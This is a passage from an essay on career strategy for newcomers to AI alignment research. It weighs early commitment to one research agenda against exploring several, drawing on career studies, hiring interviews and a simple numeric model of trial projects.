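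The forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that people will still have to decide which measures are worth improving, even if AI does all the work of improving them. If so, automation makes it easier to move to a new experimental topic, because an agent can supply much of the technical skill a newcomer lacks. The data on the pivot penalty mostly predate such help. Experience in choosing questions, which Mattsson and Shibayama linked to lasting novelty, would keep more of its value than technical skill.

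That advantage may be brief. By Sherburn's main measure, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Another measure from the same tests shows no acceleration, with performance doubling about every 15 months.

### What the career data leave out

Clay's dataset and MATS's alumni figures track people's jobs. They don't record which research agenda people started on, when they switched to another or how their later work turned out, so they can't show whether alignment researchers who explore do better than those who commit early.

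Publication databases would fill only part of the gap, because a lot of alignment research appears as forum posts, essays or code. MATS found that 75% of participants in a 2024 extension program had published results in some form, and that 57% of those had work accepted by a conference. A database of conference papers would therefore include only about 43% of participants.

MATS already has much of the data a better study would need, including applications from five groups, mentors' ratings and alumni publications. Researchers could follow all applicants, including those who were rejected, and record which agenda each person worked on every year. They could also estimate what a trial adds by comparing the 126 people who received offers in summer 2026 with the 63 on the waiting list, who were ranked nearly as highly.

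## Should a newcomer to alignment commit early to one agenda?

Published advice to newcomers supports both early commitment and exploration. Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, tells people entering AI governance to pick one topic and try to become an expert in it. Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, tells beginners to reconsider their project every week or two and drop it unless it looks truly promising. Both are experienced researchers, but neither compares people who followed the advice with people who didn't. Their advice is most useful for its arguments, which research on other careers can partly test.

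### The case for committing early

People who favor early commitment can argue that depth takes time, that large moves hurt a career, that employers want proof of skill, and that little time may be left.

Someone who stays on one agenda gains experience in it fastest, and Alnor found that teams more experienced in a topic were more likely to write hit papers on it. But newcomers seem to reach the frontier much sooner in alignment than in biomedicine. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, recommends spending at most a month on the basics before starting research, and reports that fellows new to the subject often publish at a top conference within a few months. Ngo thinks a newcomer to governance could advance knowledge of a topic within six months. These estimates probably describe able people with good mentors, but even if an ordinary newcomer needs three times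 as long, the wrong choice would set them back a year or two rather than a decade. Alignment theory may be an exception, since Ngo thinks it requires exceptional mathematical skill and a deep understanding of machine learning theory.

Joining a young agenda early can also make someone a leading expert quickly. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that people who enter a small, fast-growing field can soon be among its most experienced members. But Nanda attributed this success mostly to luck, and interviews rarely include people who were equally early to an agenda that stalled.

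*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* provides the best evidence on how changing disciplines sets beginners back. It compares applicants to PhD programs at a large US university who had similar grades and backgrounds. Those who made an average-sized change of discipline were 0.8 percentage points less likely to get in, compared with an overall admission rate of 15%. Those who enrolled were also about 11% less likely to graduate at any given time.

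An average change in that study is about as large as moving from physics to astronomy. Moving from computer hardware to computer science theory is less than a quarter as far, and for a move of that size the estimates imply a drop of only 0.2 points in admission and about 3% in the rate of graduating. Switching between two experimental alignment agendas is probably closer to the hardware example, so the penalty is a stronger argument against entering alignment from a distant field than against trying a second agenda within it.

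Even for large changes, the cause is uncertain. People who change discipline may be more likely to leave a program because they are less attached to any discipline. Some of the physicists in Yu's *Become a better you* (2021) whose citations rose as they changed direction may just have been recovering from a weak period, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every change does harm.

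AI safety employers want proof of skill. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Organizations had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so they looked for candidates who needed little supervision. They were most persuaded by having worked with the candidate directly, or by a strong reference from a trusted colleague. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers want a track record, which can be years of work or a few impressive projects.

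This is a good reason to finish projects and to work closely with someone who can vouch for the results. It is a weaker reason to stay on one agenda, because good projects on two agendas also make a track record. The evidence on PhD admissions is similar. Experience in a mentored undergraduate research program was associated with an 8-point higher chance of admission, a difference ten times as large as the penalty for an average change of discipline. Having a recommender in the new field may remove about three-quarters of that penalty, but the estimate is imprecise.

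The last premise of the case for committing early is that advanced AI may soon make human research less useful, leaving no time to explore. But having little time is a much stronger reason to avoid long trials than short ones. It is also a reason not to commit to an agenda that needs ten years to produce anything.

### The case for exploring first

Exploring is most valuable to people who can't tell in advance what suits them. Ngo argues that the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one outweighs most other differences between jobs in AI safety. Nobody has measured this, but many of the doctoral students Roach and Sauermann studied misjudged research careers.

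That finding concerns a whole way of life, but two agendas that both involve experiments on language models may feel much the same from day to day, so someone who dislikes one will often dislike the other. Uncertainty about fit is therefore a stronger reason to try both theory and experiments, or both research and governance, than to try three kinds of interpretability.

Agendas also go out of fashion. Nanda warns that interpretability has fads that last about a year, and that newcomers who learn from older papers may start on one just as others are leaving it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the Google DeepMind team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little in the first half of the year.

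This shows that newcomers should be able to leave an agenda easily, but not that they should explore several before committing to one. A student who tried three agendas in early 2024 might still have chosen sparse autoencoders, since an experienced team hadn't yet found their limits. Trying several agendas teaches students much more about themselves than about which agenda will last. They can better protect themselves against a failed agenda by learning methods that carry over to other agendas and regularly checking whether their work is producing useful results.

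A first agenda may also shape what a person later considers important. TsviBT, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, argues that people often go for years without questioning the assumptions behind their work, and by then they have built their careers on them. The closest evidence is that life scientists resemble their supervisors in how willing they are to take risks, and that this resemblance lasts. This suggests that a newcomer should choose a mentor carefully, or work with more than one, but it is little help in deciding how many agendas to try.

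Finally, breadth might help people judge which problems matter. The employers in the MATS Research interviews said that research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities, was especially hard to find. They currently prefer "iterators", who quickly run experiments on established agendas. But most of the technical organizations expect "connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. The interviewees also recommended broad exposure to the field, including forecasting and the assumptions behind different agendas.

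These are employers' predictions, and MATS Research had not formally checked how accurate its 2024 report on hiring needs was. Sampling agendas also may not be the best way to develop taste. Nanda advises beginners to mostly ignore taste until they can run and interpret experiments, because feedback on big choices comes slowly. Ngo likewise recommends gaining expertise in one topic and then branching out, rather than starting with broad strategy. Mattsson and Shibayama linked practice in formulating research questions to lasting novelty, and a newcomer can get that practice within one agenda.

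### Putting numbers on a trial

The earlier trial model can combine some of these considerations. The payoffs are the same as before: 0.5 a year from the current agenda, and a 0.3 chance of 1 a year from the new one. If the trial lasts d years and each switch costs c, a researcher with T years of useful work left gains from trying the new agenda when

0.15T > 0.35d + 1.7c

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for alignment research.

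For a three-month trial of a nearby agenda, d is 0.25 and c might be 0.1, about ten weeks of output on her current agenda. The trial is then worthwhile if she has more than 1.7 years left. The earlier example, with d = 1 and c = 0.5, is closer to a year's trial of a distant agenda, and it requires more than 8 years. Switching costs account for most of the difference, making up 0.85 of the 1.2 on the right-hand side for the distant trial.

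The next table changes one assumption about the three-month trial at a time.

| Change | Trying pays if T exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.7 years |
| The trial lasts six months | 2.3 years |
| Each switch costs twice as much | 2.9 years |
| A good fit yields 0.75 a year instead of 1 | 3.4 years |
| The chance of a good fit is half as large | 3.9 years |
| She judges the fit correctly 80% of the time | 4.5 years |
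| She judges the fit correctly 70% of the time | never |

The accuracy of her judgment matters most. At 70%, even an encouraging result gives the new agenda only a 50% chance of suiting her. Its expected yield then only matches her current agenda's 0.5, so the trial can't improve her choice. The last two rows again ignore any mistakes she corrects later. Still, several organizations told MATS Research that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A newcomer may gain more by making a trial informative than by shortening it slightly.

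The gain grows in proportion to T, so someone unsure how long human research will stay useful should use the average horizon, not the most likely one. If there is a 65% chance that one year is left and a 35% chance that ten are, the average is 4.15 years. That is long enough to justify the three-month trial if she judges fit perfectly, but slightly too short if she is right 80% of the time. It is far too short for the distant trial. Someone who thinks a year of work matters more when AGI is close should give the short horizon more weight.

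Newcomers learn more about what kind of work suits them by trying a distant agenda, but doing so takes more time and effort. One way to reduce this burden is to start with a very small project. Nanda reports that many applicants new to interpretability spend a weekend on one, and expects this to teach them more about whether they want to do such research than reading would. A weekend is too short to show whether someone will be good at a subject, but it may be enough to rule out work they dislike.

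### Four strategies

| Strategy | Time before focusing | Suits | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commit at once | None | People with a strong fit already, or with only one offer | Staying after the agenda stalls |
| Survey agendas without doing research | Days to a few weeks | People still choosing between kinds of work | Learning little about fit |
| Run short projects on nearby agendas, then focus | Two to six months | Students | Finishing nothing |
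| Commit to a skill that serves several agendas | None | Mid-career engineers | AI taking over the skill |

Committing at once makes more sense for someone who already does well on an agenda, because she has less to gain from looking elsewhere. If her current agenda yields 0.8 a year instead of 0.5, the threshold for the three-month trial rises from 1.7 years to 5.2. The Chilean students with clear strengths were in a similar position. But the fit should show in finished work that other people value. Nanda notes that beginners often become convinced of a research direction before they have learned to recognize bad ones.

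A newcomer with one offer should usually take it, even if it isn't on their favorite agenda. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. At that rate, ten independent applications would give an average applicant a 26% chance of at least one offer. People who already have an offer are probably stronger than average, but waiting for a better one is still risky. The offer also comes with a mentor who can later serve as a reference. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a guide from 2022, recommends that beginners work on something their supervisor finds interesting, because the supervisor will then give them more feedback.

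A person who takes the offer can still change agendas later. In a study by Xing and colleagues, the most-cited students often kept some of their mentor's topics while adding their own, though everyone in the study had published at least 20 papers. A ten-week fellowship can serve as a trial, but a doctorate takes several years and deserves more caution. Ngo advises checking first that the supervisor would be excited to supervise work relevant to alignment.

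A newcomer can read about the main agendas without doing any research. This takes little effort and can rule out some agendas, especially for someone who mainly cares about which work would make AI safer. It also suits people who can't yet leave their jobs. But when a reader asked Nanda how long full-time newcomers should spend choosing an agenda before learning its basics, Nanda replied that trying some of the basics is one of the best ways to choose. People who only read can spend months looking for the ideal agenda without learning whether they can do research.

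**Running short projects before focusing** suits students best because they usually have the least to lose. If a student's fallback yields only 0.3 a year, the threshold for the three-month trial falls to 1.1 years. Nanda suggests up to a month on the basics, two to four weeks of projects lasting one to five days each, and then sprints of one or two weeks. These projects are all in interpretability, but a student could use the same approach for several experimental agendas.

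The evidence on hot streaks and on physicists who made frequent, short moves moderately supports this strategy, but it doesn't show that planned exploration causes success. In a competitive job market, dropping projects by default could also leave a student with no finished work to show. A sensible compromise is to drop most projects early but take at least one as far as a public write-up, which Nanda considers a beginner's best credential.

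A newcomer can commit to a skill rather than an agenda. An engineer with ten years of experience already has skills that many agendas need. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* describes two common kinds of fellow: scientists who need to learn engineering, and engineers who need to learn research. Engineers who learn to design experiments and interpret results could use those skills on almost any experimental agenda, even if their first one failed.

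Some newcomers may not need a research program at all. Several of the 38 leaders surveyed for 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* thought that talented people, or those who had spent one to three years building a relevant skill, could learn enough about AI safety from a course or fellowship. They excluded technical AI research from this advice.

The choice of skill matters because AI already does much of the coding. The organizations that MATS Research interviewed expect to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years. They found that senior engineers use AI tools better because they notice bad code, while juniors often accept it. Learning to judge and correct technical work is therefore safer than learning to write it quickly. Even someone following this strategy needs a real problem to work on, because a skill is hard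 to demonstrate in the abstract.

### Signs for stopping or staying

Citations take years to arrive, but a newcomer can learn something useful within months.

- **After two weeks:** Nanda's team tries to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks, and then looks for an objective task that would show whether an idea is true and useful. Success on such a task is a reason to continue. It is a bad sign if the project only improves its own internal score, or if a much simpler method works as well. Sparse autoencoders had both problems on some tasks.
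- **After two or three months:** The 2022 guide quotes a rough test from DeepMind for research engineers, which is whether they can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Someone who falls well short probably needs more basic skill, and moving to another experimental agenda is unlikely to help.
- **After a few successes:** Ngo suggests considering a change if even a string of successes doesn't make a person excited about the work. Disliking it while struggling is weaker evidence, since people often enjoy things more as they improve.
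- **At the end of a fellowship:** A person can ask the mentor how much of the result depended on supervision, and whether the mentor would recommend them for a job. The 2022 guide advises making it easy to give a discouraging answer, for example by explaining that it would help to know early. Doing a small project alone gives a further test of independence.

A newcomer's reason for leaving an agenda should determine how far they move. If the method failed but they enjoyed the work and did it well, they can move to a related agenda and keep using most of their skills. If the method is promising but they dislike running experiments, they should consider a different kind of work, even though that switch is harder. A single failed project is weak evidence for making either change.

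### What is good for the field

The field could benefit from people working on agendas that are bad bets for them individually. Suppose agenda A has a 50% chance of being sound and agenda B has a 20% chance. If an agenda is sound, n researchers have an n/(n + 20) chance of making it succeed, so each extra person adds less than the one before. The two agendas succeed or fail independently.

1. If all 100 newcomers choose A, the chance of success is 0.5 × 100/120, or 42%.
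2. If 80 choose A and 20 choose B, A has a 40% chance and B a 10% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 46%.
3. Each person on B is only a quarter as likely as someone on A to have worked on a success, so they would all do better for their own careers by moving to A.

The field needs some people to take the agenda with worse odds, but jobs and mentors tend to be on the popular one. TsviBT argues that the hardest alignment problems attract less funding and fewer positions, mentors and collaborators because it is difficult to show progress on them, and advises people who work on them to make sure they can leave. A newcomer who cares mainly about reducing risk from AI might still choose the less popular agenda, but one who needs a job next year has good reason not to.

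Scientific communities have gained much from people who crossed between fields, such as the physicists who helped to launch molecular biology. But the PhD applicants who changed discipline were themselves at a disadvantage, whatever their new fields gained. AI may widen this gap between individual and collective interests. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study by James Evans and colleagues of 41 million papers. Scientists who wrote papers partly or wholly with AI published more than three times as many papers as others and advanced faster in their careers, but AI tools favored established fields over new ideas. If alignment researchers face the same incentives, more of them may crowd into agendas with easily measured results.

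A field can be varied without each person exploring. If 80 people commit to agenda A and 20 to agenda B for their whole careers, the field covers both, but if all 100 try both and then choose A, it ends up covering only one. Exploration also takes up mentors' scarce time, unless newcomers do their first projects alone. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that AI safety needs a portfolio of different methods. Funders can support such a portfolio more directly by paying people to stay on neglected agendas, and by helping them move if the work fails, than by encouraging every newcomer to sample the popular ones.
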